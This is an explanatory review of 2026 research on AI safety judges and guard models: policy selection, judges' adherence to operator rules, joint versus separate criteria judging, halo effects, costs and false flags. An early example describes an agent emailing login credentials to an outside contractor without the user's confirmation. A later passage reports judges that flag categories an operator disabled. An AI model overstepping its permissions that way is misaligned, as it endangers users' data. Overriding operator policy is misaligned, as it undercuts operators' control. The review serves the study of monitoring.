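1. The model reads the full record of a task (the user's instructions, the agent's actions and their results), together with a short description of what each policy in a library covers.
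2. It requests the policies that seem to apply, up to a maximum of five.
3. The software returns the full text of those policies.
4. The model explains how the text applies to the record and gives a verdict of safe or unsafe.

In one example, a user asks an agent to help a colleague get access to a database. The agent finds the login details in a file and emails them to an outside contractor without asking the user. The guard model requests the full text of the policy on external messaging, which prohibits sending credentials outside the organization without the user's explicit confirmation, and returns "unsafe".

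Jiang and colleagues first trained the model on examples that included the right policy, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and receives a reward for good ones. They gave 60 percent of the reward for the correct verdict, 30 percent for requesting the right policy, and 10 percent for using the required format. To keep the model from memorizing each policy's position, they shuffled and renumbered the library for every example and added irrelevant and fake policies.

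Reinforcement learning raised the rate of correct selection from about 94.4 to 98.5 percent. A selection counts as correct if it includes the right policy, and the average number of policies requested also rose, from about 1.9 to 3.2, so some of the improvement probably came from requesting more policies. The model was not requesting them at random, though, since it chose fake policies less than 1 percent of the time.

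Across six benchmarks, the finished model averaged an F1 of 88.15 out of 100, compared with 85.83 for a version trained without policy selection. This is good evidence that practice in selecting policies helps a judge learn, but the comparison is between two ways of training a model, not between selective and exhaustive review.

Most of the remaining errors did not come from selection. On validation examples, the finished model chose the wrong policy 1.4 percent of the time but gave the wrong verdict about 10 percent of the time, so wrong choices of policy could explain at most about a seventh of the wrong verdicts.

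Better category selection also did not always lead to better verdicts. On OpenAgentSafety, a set of 289 records of agents using real tools such as browsers and messaging platforms, the model scored 72.20 after supervised training but 62.79 after reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that which version is better may depend on where a company plans to use it.

They also varied the size of the library. As it grew from 10 policies to 50, correct selection fell from about 99.4 to 97.1 percent, as expected with more wrong options. Yet average F1 rose from 86.1 with 10 policies to 88.1 with 40, and was 87.9 with 50, because a longer list was more likely to contain a useful rule. Most of the F1 loss with the smallest library came from two of the six benchmarks, so a company couldn't safely infer from an average that a short list suits its own product.

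We shouldn't expect a selection rate as high as 98.5 percent from a selector working through a list of harm categories. Jiang and colleagues organized their policies by what the agent is doing, and each policy covers the risks of that kind of operation. The apparent topic is then an excellent guide to the relevant policy, because anything that goes wrong while sending an email should fall under the email policy. A meal-planning company could likewise write a single recipe policy that covers both allergens and poisons, but someone would have to think of poisons when writing it.

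The training data may also make selection look easier than it is in practice. Each case has only one reference policy, so if an agent breaks two, the selector can get a perfect score while overlooking one. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real rules may overlap or be missing from the library.

### What a shorter list leaves out

A test on Reddit comments comes closer to a direct comparison of selective and exhaustive review. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks an answer from a list instead of writing text, on pairs of comments from the same discussion. One comment in each pair broke a named rule of its community, and the other complied with the rules. In one condition, the list contained all the community's rules. In another, it contained only the rules broken in similar past cases retrieved by a search. Both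 lists included the option "No rules broken".

With all the rules available, Jev identified the violated rule for 43.9 percent of the offending comments and cleared 63.2 percent of the compliant ones. With only the retrieved rules, it identified the violated rule for 28.7 percent and cleared 87.6 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 53.6 to 58.2 percent, so a company that looked only at accuracy would prefer the shorter list, even though Jev found about a third fewer violations with it.

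The product formula implies that the retrieval supplied the right rule roughly 65 percent of the time (28.7 ÷ 43.9), assuming Jev was equally good at recognizing a violation whenever the right rule was on its list. The true figure could be higher, since a shorter list may also have made Jev more inclined to answer that no rule was broken. Either way, choosing rules by resemblance to past cases works badly for new kinds of violations.

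Averages can also hide poor selection of rare categories. Dong, She and colleagues (2026), in *GMP*, asked more than 20 language models to name every violation in a text. Of the 980 harmful texts, 81 percent contained more than one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when every label counted equally but 0.54 when every category did, because it did well on common categories such as insults (575 labels) and poorly on rare ones such as drug abuse (34 labels). The models were naming violations rather than choosing policies, but the tasks are similar, since a selector also reads a text and names the categories it may violate. Toxic substances would be a rare category for a meal planner, so an average selection rate of 95 percent would be very weak evidence that a selector picks that category when it is relevant.

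In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when they asked models to predict whether an agent's upcoming actions would break a safety rule. Because most actions were harmless, accuracy could stay fairly high even when the models missed many risky actions and failed to name the policies involved.

### Do judges keep to the rules they receive?

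A judge can also select the relevant rules itself from a prompt that contains all of them. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) trained a guard model to work out what the user is really trying to do, identify the relevant rules, and consider only those. It then returns "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the violated rules. To save time, the model does the first two steps in ten internal states, called latent tokens, instead of writing out its reasoning. It took about 0.75 seconds per example, while a model of similar size that wrote out its reasoning took 8.4 seconds.

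LPG gave the right verdict for 96.9 percent of examples in GuardSet-X, where a single rule decides each case. It was right on only 72.2 percent (F1 58.8) of a modified version of DynaBench, where each example comes with 13.8 rules on average and as many as 91. The DynaBench examples may be harder for other reasons too, but small models clearly can't yet reliably find the few relevant rules in a long list.

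Before building LPG, Li and colleagues ran two tests of whether existing judges base their verdicts on the rules in the prompt. In the first, they took content that violated a rule and deleted that rule while leaving the others in place, so the correct verdict became "safe". They tested the small general-purpose model Qwen3-4B, a version of it that writes out its reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to apply an operator's own rules.

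| Judge | Verdict flipped to safe after removal of the violated rule |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

DynaGuard did worst, even though it was built to follow custom rules. Li and colleagues conclude that its specialized training weakened an ability that ordinary instruction-following models retain. Another possible explanation is that some remaining rules overlapped with the deleted one, so a judge could still reasonably object. Such overlap would not explain why the three models differed so much on the same task.

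The second probe changed only the order of the rules, which should make no difference. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.65 percent to an average of 74.23 over three orderings, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 75.60 to 72.83. The version with written reasoning barely changed, from 77.25 to 77.68. GuardReasoner-3B, another guard model, improved from 60.70 to 67.07 but gave consistent verdicts only about 66 percent of the time. A company that tests a judge with its categories in one fixed order may therefore be misled about how well the judge applies them.

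*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges under different versions of a safety policy. Ten were general-purpose models and three were guard models, and the test material was in English, French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. The basic policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Human annotators had recorded which categories each request touched on and how severely, so the researchers could work out the correct verdict under a different policy without new labels.

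One alternative policy defined all self-harm content as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. A stricter one prohibited any mention of the five subjects, including requests for self-harm resources. On the 779 multilingual examples, the judges changed about 5 percent of their verdicts, although the new policies required them to change more than 15 percent. Their accuracy fell by as much as 15 percentage points. Removing the basic policy made almost no difference, because that policy resembled what the models had already learned to classify as unsafe.

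The judges seem to have understood the new policies. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "Category A" and "Category B" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts under the same alternative policies. They still changed fewer than the policies required, but the improvement suggests that the word "unsafe" leads a model to apply the standards it learned in training.

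The researchers also tried a policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges followed it, even when this meant passing harmful requests. The Claude models still flagged 15 to 35 percent of those requests, which were errors under the policy. Some operators might welcome this, because a judge that flags child exploitation material even when a badly written policy allows it is a useful safeguard. But an operator that had deliberately switched off a category would still get flags for it.

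In both studies, leaving a category out of the prompt did not reliably stop a judge from applying it. The results also suggest that small changes to a list may be the hardest to enforce. Li and colleagues' three judges called almost everything safe when every rule was deleted, and most of Alloula and colleagues' judges followed the sports policy. Judges had more trouble when a change left most of a familiar safety policy in place, as selective review does.

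For selective review, this means that the product formula needs a second term. If *s* is the chance of selecting the right category, *d* the chance that the judge then flags the violation, and *u* the chance that it flags the violation without the right policy,

overall sensitivity = *s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *u*.

With *s* at 0.95, *d* at 0.90 and *u* at 0.40, sensitivity rises from 0.855 to 0.875. A company can't rely on this gain, because *u* varies between judges and is probably lowest for unusual rules that no model learned in training. A judge that applies missing policies also weakens one benefit of selection, because it can raise false flags in categories that the selector left out.

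Small differences in wording make the judge's behavior even harder to predict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared rewrites that made a policy stricter or more lenient with rewrites that changed its structure but not its meaning. The judges reacted about as strongly to both. An operator who edits a prompt to remove a category may therefore see verdicts change for reasons unrelated to the category.

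### Rules that apply only in some settings

Despite these difficulties, there is a good case for checking only the relevant categories, because no single set of rules is right everywhere. Alloula and colleagues note that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries and acceptable elsewhere, and that violence is normal in fiction but often restricted in a general-purpose chatbot. Dong and colleagues wrote four sets of rules for different websites, each allowing anything it didn't expressly forbid. Their shopping site forbids all insults in reviews, while their esports chat forbids only insults about gender. A judge that applied the shopping site's rules to the esports chat would give many wrong verdicts, however well it understood those rules.

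Such mistakes can harm the people a service is meant to help. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a user of a health forum asks about pain during masturbation. The forum permits sexual topics, so the post breaks no rule, but a judge applying a general ban on sexual content would remove it. Models often did not change their verdicts when a setting allowed something they had learned to treat as harmful.

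Using the right rules for a setting also catches violations that a general list does not cover. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 and 4 often labeled an agent's behavior "safe" when it clearly violated the policies for its task. General guard models similarly missed violations of financial and legal rules in the POLY-GUARD benchmark.

This argument supports leaving out rules that do not apply, which is different from leaving out rules that are merely unlikely to matter. The health forum permits sexual topics, so its judge does not need a general ban on them. A meal planner's ban on poisonous recipes always applies, even though most of its recipes contain no poison. A company can decide once which rules apply to a whole product by reading its own policies. Deciding which rules are likely to matter requires a prediction about each output, and the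 selector can miss a disguised harm when it makes that prediction.

Automatic selection can pick rules that don't apply. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026) describes a moderation system that retrieves rules and past cases resembling the text under review. A rule about demeaning claims against a group led it to label ordinary questions about social background and life outcomes as discrimination. It could also retrieve past cases involving mental-health risk when a text mentioned loneliness. The retrieved material was close to the subject, but it was too broad or lacked the exceptions that would have shown it didn't apply.

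Relevant rules are also harder to select when rules depend on one another. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for moderating images with text, breaks policies into small rules and records the relations between them. One rule may apply only if another holds, and a rule about a post's purpose may change the effect of a rule about its content. Suppose a platform bans images of graphic injuries but exempts news reports. A selector that retrieves the ban without the exemption has found a relevant rule, but the judge will still wrongly remove a war correspondent's photograph of an injury.

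## Does judging many categories at once make a judge less accurate?

The other policies in a judge's prompt may change how it applies the relevant one. Li and colleagues lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by about seven points just by shuffling its rules. If such interference were severe, checking every category in one call would give worse verdicts, and a company would have to shorten its list or pay for separate calls. Several studies from 2026 show that judging categories together changes many individual verdicts. Their results differ on whether it lowers accuracy, and the study that used the newest judges found no overall loss.

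### Four tests for interference

A judge is free of interference if its verdict on one criterion never depends on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Tencent, puts this as an equation. Let M(c, R)[r] be the verdict of judge M on criterion r when it reads conversation c with the set of criteria R. Then

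M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r] for all sets R and R′ that contain r.

For the meal planner, the verdict on toxic substances should be the same whether the prompt contains that policy alone, that policy and the three on food, or all twenty. Nobody can check every set, because each category on a list of twenty belongs to 524,288 of them. The researchers instead change the set in four ways and count how many verdicts change:

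- Expansion compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict when the judge also has the rest of the list.
- Subsetting compares a small set with a larger one that contains it.
- Reordering keeps the same criteria but changes their order.
- Noise injection adds criteria written for unrelated conversations.

Noise injection is the closest to exhaustive review, in which most categories have nothing to do with the output.

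The researchers tested four open models on three datasets. One dataset, HealthBench, contains medical conversations with yes-or-no criteria for a good answer, and the judge received up to ten criteria at a time. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on 88.7 percent of the criteria whether it judged them together or separately. All the verdicts matched in only 36 percent of the conversations. This lower figure largely follows from the first, since ten independent verdicts that each match 88.7 percent of the time would all match only about 30 percent of the time. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, verdicts matched on 73.3 percent of the criteria, and all of them matched in 8 percent of the conversations. Random variation can't explain the differences between joint and separate verdicts, because each model gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time when the researchers repeated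 an evaluation.

Whether interference grows with the length of the list depends on the kind of verdict. The table shows how Qwen3-32B's joint verdicts differed from its separate ones on HealthBench and on ResearchQA, where judges score answers to scientific questions on a five-point scale.

| Criteria judged together | HealthBench: share of yes-or-no verdicts that changed | ResearchQA: average change in score |
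|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.5% | 0.203 |
| 4 | 11.8% | 0.335 |
| 8 | 11.6% | 0.362 |

The scores drifted further as the list of criteria grew, but the yes-or-no verdicts hardly did. On HealthBench, nearly all the interference appeared as soon as the judge had a second criterion. Harm categories usually call for a yes or no, so this is mildly reassuring for companies with long lists. Weaker models may be more affected by longer lists, though. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of changed HealthBench verdicts rose from 20.3 percent with two criteria to 26.7 percent with eight.

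Adding unrelated criteria changed 10.8 percent of Qwen3-32B's verdicts on HealthBench, and reordering changed 10 percent. Since the two figures are so close, unrelated criteria may affect verdicts no more than other prompt changes do. Perhaps some verdicts are borderline and flip after almost any change to the prompt.

Interference may arise because a joint judge writes its analyses one after another, so earlier ones can influence later ones. The researchers examined ten examples from ResearchQA and found that Qwen3-14B gave about 17 percent of its attention (the weight a model places on each part of the text) to its analysis of the first criterion while writing about the second. In another case, the judge scored an answer that correctly named a concept in business ethics but cited no source. When judging factuality alone, it gave 3 out of 5 and wrote that the concept was accurate. When judging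 three criteria together, it lowered the factuality score to 2 and wrote that the answer provided no factual evidence, but raised the comprehension score from 3 to 4.

Judging criteria jointly can change a verdict without making it less accurate. The researchers compared the judges' HealthBench verdicts with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1. Qwen3-32B agreed with it on 83 percent of criteria when judging separately and 81.5 percent when judging jointly. But two of the four models agreed with it more often when judging jointly, and Qwen3-8B's agreement rose from 72.9 to 77.3 percent. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so agreement with it is only a rough measure of accuracy, but these results don't suggest that interference mostly turns right verdicts into wrong ones.

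### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

Interference can be reduced by training. The same researchers developed a method called SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment), which teaches a model to judge jointly as it would judge separately and needs no human labels:

1. The model judges all the criteria in one pass and writes an analysis and a verdict for each.
2. Software cuts this text into one segment per criterion.
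3. A slowly updated copy of the model reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt, and computes how likely it would have been to write each word.
4. Training moves the model's own word probabilities toward those of the copy, while a second term in the calculation preserves the format of the verdicts.

The method worked well on graded scores. After training, Qwen3-8B's average deviation on ResearchQA stayed at about 0.08 whether it judged two criteria or eight, and the share of answers on which all its scores matched rose from 22 to 59 percent. On HealthBench, which uses yes-or-no verdicts, the same share rose from 22 to 34 percent for Qwen3-8B but stayed at 36 percent for Qwen3-32B. The researchers suggest that Qwen3-32B was already fairly consistent on HealthBench and that yes-or-no verdicts provide less training signal.

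Greater consistency did not always mean greater accuracy. Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts on HealthBench agreed with GPT-4.1 77.3 percent of the time before training and 73.1 percent after. The trained models also wrote longer analyses, which reduces the saving from joint judging. Qwen3-32B's average output on HealthBench grew from 466 to 762 tokens (word fragments).

SARA treats the verdict from judging each criterion separately as the correct one, but the researchers acknowledge that related criteria can sometimes supply useful context. For example, Llama Guard's criminal planning policy depends on its other policies, so training a judge to ignore those would make it worse at applying the criminal planning policy.

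### Halo effects

Teachers who like an essay's style tend to give it better marks for its argument too, which psychologists call the halo effect. AI judges show something similar when they score several qualities at once. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that when GPT-4 scored four qualities of a summary in one output, its scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together. GPT-4's earlier scores evidently determined its later ones.

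The halo can also affect the overall verdict. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges for an overall preference between replies and for separate preferences on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. The style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores, while the safety scores were nearly identical for most of the models compared. A company that read only such a judge's overall score would learn very little about safety, even though the judge had assessed it.

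Separate calls reduce the effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had AI judges mark Brazilian exam essays on five competencies and measured how strongly the marks correlated beyond what essay quality explained. For six of the cheaper judges, scoring each competency in its own call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six.

Human raters may be no less prone to halo than AI judges. Sunkavalli's original comparison suggested that AI judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared AI marks for Portuguese essays with human marks for English ones. When both marked the same English essays, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved because the results depend heavily on how halo is calculated.

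A halo could cause both false flags and missed harms. A judge that has just found a reply hateful may be too likely to call it harassment as well. A judge that has just given a meal plan nineteen easy "safe" verdicts might be more likely to miss the poison covered by the twentieth category. These are guesses, since none of the three studies measured halo among harm categories.

### Two comparisons that disagree

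*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides 3,486 items with known correct verdicts, which can be used to test whether joint judging reduces accuracy. Each item consists of an instruction to an AI model, the model's response, and one yes-or-no criterion, such as whether the response keeps to a required format. On a sample of these items, two judges assessed the criteria either separately or jointly, with and without writing their reasons first. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the response met and on those it didn't. Scores are percentages, and guessing would score 50.

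| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate judging, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| Joint judging, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Separate judging, without reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| Joint judging, without reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |

Judging criteria together lowered accuracy by 7 to 12 points, a large drop given that each original instruction came with only about five criteria. Much of the drop occurred in conversations with several turns, where GPT-4.1 with reasoning scored 83.5 percent when it judged criteria separately and 57.9 percent when it judged them together. When the criteria came from a system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model), the difference was less than 2 points for both judges.

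The way Pan and colleagues chose their items probably exaggerates the loss. Four strong judges first assessed each full list in one pass, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The same judges then assessed those criteria separately, and where they now agreed, the researchers treated their shared verdict as the correct answer. Both steps favor separate judging. The labels are fairly good, since human annotators agreed with 85 percent of a random sample of 160.

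*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a comparison from autumn 2026, had very different results. It used three newer judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each gave 5,003 verdicts on nine sets of human-labelled material, including chemistry answers, medical replies, learners' essays and dialogues. The judges assessed every criterion separately and then, eight days later, assessed all the criteria for each text together.

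Three judges and nine sets make 27 comparisons of accuracy. In 16 of them the two methods were at parity, meaning the data ruled out a difference of more than about 5 points. Seven were inconclusive, and four showed a difference. Joint judging raised accuracy on the learners' essays by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on answers to questions from Reddit, and Gemini's by 4.5 points on replies from AI assistants. With 27 comparisons, a few such differences are likely to appear by chance. After Rao and Callison-Burch corrected for this, only the two gains clearly remained, although Luna's loss also held up in one of their two tests.

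The gains on the essays are less impressive than they look because both judges marked the essays much too harshly. When judging separately, Luna matched the human mark only 14.1 percent of the time. Joint judging made Luna less harsh and raised this to about 20 percent, which is still very poor. Without the essays, joint judging changed overall accuracy by −0.5 points for Luna, −0.7 for Gemini and +1.2 for DeepSeek, and none of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

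The results most relevant to harm categories come from the chemistry answers and medical replies, where every criterion required a yes or no. All six of those comparisons were at parity, with differences between −0.9 and +2.2 points. However, the chemistry answers had about seven criteria each and the medical replies only two, so even these results provide little evidence about a list of twenty.

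The newer judges still showed interference. Their joint and separate verdicts differed for 24.3 percent of criteria with Luna, 11.6 percent with Gemini and 22.6 percent with DeepSeek. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency, because sending the same joint request twice changed 13.8, 7.4 and 12.1 percent of verdicts on a sample of the texts. On that sample, switching between joint and separate judging changed verdicts more often than a rerun did, by 9.5 percentage points for Luna, 3.5 for Gemini and 10.3 for DeepSeek. The extra changes had little net effect on accuracy, because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong.

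An average can hide a serious drop in accuracy on one criterion. Luna's overall accuracy on the essays rose, but its accuracy on cohesion fell from 44.6 to 32.6 percent. If a company switched to joint judging, its judge could similarly become worse at detecting self-harm even if its average accuracy stayed the same.

### Why the results might differ

The obvious explanation is that newer judges may be better at keeping criteria apart. Pan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-32B, which are much older than the judges in the second comparison. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were generally more consistent on HealthBench but not on ResearchQA. The explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has run old and new judges on the same items with the criteria judged both jointly and separately.

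Reasoning may also explain the difference, since all three of the newer judges reason at length before they answer, but the existing evidence doesn't favor this explanation. Writing out reasons raised every score in Pan and colleagues' test, but the advantage of separate judging barely shrank, from 8.0 to 7.5 points for Qwen2.5-32B and from 12.1 to 11.7 for GPT-4.1. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-14B gave fully matching scores on 23 percent of ResearchQA answers normally and 22 percent in its extended reasoning mode. But written reasoning did protect a small Qwen model when Li and colleagues shuffled its safety rules. Rao and Callison-Burch never ran their judges without reasoning, so their study can't show whether it made the difference.

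The type of criterion must matter somewhat, because the results vary so much between datasets. A yes-or-no format evidently doesn't prevent a loss of accuracy, since all of Pan and colleagues' criteria had that format. Joint judging may reduce accuracy more when the judge checks whether a model kept to an instruction across a long conversation than when it checks whether an answer mentions a chemical bond. Testing this would require varying the type of criterion while keeping the judge and the list length fixed, which none of these studies did.

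The selection of items alone could explain much of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues kept only criteria on which strong judges had disagreed, while Rao and Callison-Burch used whole lists or random samples. Most harm verdicts in ordinary use are easy, so Rao and Callison-Burch's design is closer to what a company would experience on average, though Pan and colleagues' may be a better guide to borderline cases.

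### The price of separate calls

Separate judging may be slightly more accurate for some judges, but a company has to decide whether the gain is worth the cost. Rao and Callison-Burch found that joint judging reduced the number of requests from 5,003 to 1,021, but the bills fell by much less.

| Judge | Separate judging | Joint judging | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.84 | $1.01 | 45% |
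| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $20.59 | $11.52 | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $4.18 | $3.40 | 19% |

DeepSeek's saving would have been 36 percent at its list prices. The researchers accessed the model through an intermediary that sent requests to a different mix of suppliers each time, which may explain part of the gap.

Judging criteria together saved only a modest amount because most of the money went on output, and a judge has to reason about every criterion whether it receives them together or separately. Providers also charge less for text that repeats the beginning of a recent request, which made the repeated instructions cheap for Luna and DeepSeek. The relative cost of separate judging rose with the number of criteria, but much more slowly. For dialogues with about ten criteria each, separate judging required ten times as many requests to Gemini and cost 2.47 times as much.

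These ratios may not apply to small guard models that answer with a single word. Because they produce so little output, most of the cost would come from reading the same conversation twenty times. A company could reduce that cost by putting the conversation at the start of each request and the policy at the end, so that the provider can discount the repeated text. Rao and Callison-Burch put the criterion before the conversation, so the provider could discount little beyond the general instructions.

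### Accuracy on several safety policies at once

Most of the evidence on joint judging concerns quality criteria, not harm categories. Quality criteria, such as whether an essay is cohesive or a medical answer mentions a symptom, usually apply to the text being judged, and texts often meet them. Most harm categories, such as whether a reply breaks a policy on weapons, are irrelevant to most outputs, and violations are rare. A judge might easily dismiss nineteen irrelevant policies, or it might start answering "safe" by default.

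OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the gpt-oss-safeguard models has the most direct figures for harm policies. In an internal test, OpenAI put several policies in each prompt and counted an answer as accurate only if the model judged every policy correctly. The table compares the safeguard models with the general-purpose gpt-oss models that OpenAI trained them from.

| Model size | Safeguard version: correct on all policies | Original version: correct on all policies |
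|---|---|---|
| 120b | 46.3% | 32.5% |
| 20b | 43.6% | 32.1% |

OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner did best, at 52.2 percent, while the much larger gpt-5-thinking reached 43.2 percent.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the safeguard models are wrong more than half the time. If a judge is right 95 percent of the time on each of 14 categories, the length of Llama Guard's list, and its errors are independent, then the chance that it gets all of them right is

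0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49.

A score of 46.3 percent could therefore come from a judge that is about 94.6 percent accurate on each of 14 policies, or about 86 percent accurate on each of five. OpenAI does not state how many policies it used, so nobody outside the company can work out the accuracy per policy. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult texts, so a judge could reach the same score with lower accuracy on each policy.

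The strict measure also penalizes mistakes that many companies wouldn't care about. If a judge correctly flags a reply as hate but wrongly adds harassment, it fails, although the company would block the reply either way. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, both safeguard models reached an F1 of 0.829.

OpenAI did not report how the same models perform with one policy at a time, so its test shows how hard it is to get a whole list right, but not whether judging the policies together lowers accuracy. A judge with 95 percent accuracy in each of 14 separate calls would also get all of them right only 49 percent of the time.

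### Itemized checks and overall judgments

A company could avoid lists and ask the judge one general question, such as whether a reply is harmful. A study of medical notes tested how much a general question misses. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. A second model often checks the draft, where the most common error is an omission.

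Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of notes in which one version was complete and the other had a single flaw. The flaw was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202. The researchers tested eight versions of a judge that gives an overall verdict on the note. The judges rated the flawed note below the complete one 79 to 94 percent of the time when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 percent. Fox and colleagues argue that an omission leaves the judge with no text to point to.

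Checking facts one by one caught part of what these judges missed. In one method, a model lists the important facts in the consultation without seeing the note, and the judge then decides whether the note contains each fact. On pairs held back for testing, this method ranked 78.6 percent of omission pairs correctly, compared with 53 to 65 percent in different runs of the best overall judge.

Fox and colleagues also examined which part of the method helped. When they gave an overall judge the list of facts but still asked for a single score, its result rose from 57.0 to 63.4 percent, about a third of the full improvement. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact. Extra reasoning helped too, but an overall judge with both the list and a large reasoning budget reached only 69.9 percent.

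The items have to be concrete. A judge that rated notes on several abstract dimensions, instead of checking facts, scored 56.8 percent on omissions, little better than guessing. A harm category such as "dangerous content" is closer to an abstract dimension than to a fact, so dividing "harmful" into twenty equally vague categories may help very little. A policy that names particular things to look for might help more.

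In practice a judge sees one note without its twin, and its sensitivity is then much lower.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best overall judge | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate fact list, flag if a critical fact is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One call that lists the facts and checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The last method is a form of joint judging, because a single prompt tells the model to list the facts and check each one. So the benefit of itemizing doesn't depend on making a separate call for each item. The method needs a large reasoning budget to work, but it cost about a tenth as much as the separate fact list when each consultation had one note. It still missed almost two thirds of the flawed notes, and it caught only 7 percent of omissions when the note restated the missing fact elsewhere.

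Accuracy also depends on how a company combines the individual verdicts. Averaging them hides a single failure, because one absent fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. On the held-back notes, flagging any note with an absent critical fact caught 20.6 percent of omissions. Applying a threshold to the average of the same verdicts caught 7.6 percent, with the same rate of false flags. ShieldGemma similarly takes the highest category score as its overall score instead of the mean.

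These results call for caution. Fox and colleagues built their test notes by listing facts from the consultation, much as their itemized judge does, which could give that judge an unfair advantage. They reply that a simpler fact-checking method with its own prompts ranked the pairs about as well. How poorly overall judges perform also depends on the model. When Fox and colleagues repeated one of the eight designs with a Gemini model, it flagged about 20 percent of notes with omissions and at most 3.6 percent of complete ones, though that model also had more room to reason.

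Working from a list can also make a judge worse at noticing problems the list doesn't cover. With the separate fact list, the judge ranked only 66.1 percent of additions and alterations correctly, compared with 93.9 percent for the best overall judge. It had checked for facts that should be in the note, not for statements that shouldn't. The single call did well on both kinds of error, ranking 97.8 percent of additions and alterations correctly.

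Most harms resemble additions because the harmful text is in the reply. The poisonous salt substitute appears in the meal plan, so the difficulty of spotting omissions does not explain why a judge might miss it. But some policies require a reply to include something, such as a disclaimer on medical advice or an allergen warning on a recipe. For these, a specific question such as "Does the reply tell the user which ingredients contain nuts?" is likely to work better than asking whether anything important is missing.

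## How many false alarms does each extra category add?

Giving each category its own call prevents interference, but false flags still accumulate as the list grows. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a harmless output for any one category with probability *f*, and its errors in different categories are independent. It clears the output on one category with probability 1 − *f* and on all *K* categories with probability (1 − *f*)ᴷ. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

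P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ.

If *f* is 1 percent, a judge that applies 3 categories flags 3.0 percent of harmless outputs, and a judge that applies 14, the number on Llama Guard's list, flags 13.1 percent. Each extra category adds slightly less than the one before, because some of its false flags fall on outputs that another category already flagged. The fourteenth category adds 0.88 percentage points.

Real errors are probably correlated, since an odd phrase in a harmless recipe may look both violent and dangerous. If the same outputs triggered every category, P would stay at 1 percent however long the list was. If no output triggered more than one category, P would reach its maximum of 14 percent. The figure for independent errors is close to that maximum, so the formula will usually overstate P.

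Categories also differ in error rate, and one bad category can account for most of the false flags. Thirteen categories with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent each would together flag 1.3 percent of harmless outputs. Adding a fourteenth with a rate of 5 percent raises this to 6.2 percent. A company in that position should rewrite the policy for the fourteenth category before it considers selective review.

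### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot produces 100,000 outputs, of which 100 contain a violation. Eighty of the violations fall in the 3 categories that the product's topic suggests, and 20 fall in the other 11. The judge catches 90 percent of violations in any category it checks. Its false-flag rate is 0.5 percent per category, and its errors are independent.

| | Selective review (3 categories) | Exhaustive review (14 categories) |
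|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 72 | 90 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | about 1,490 | about 6,770 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1 in 22 | 1 in 76 |

Checking all 14 categories catches 18 more violations than checking only the 3 topical ones, but it adds about 5,280 false flags, or 293 for each extra violation caught. The topical categories alone produce about 21 false flags per violation caught. The judge is equally skilled in all 14 categories, so the difference comes from the base rate, which is about 27 violations in each topical category and fewer than two in each of the others.

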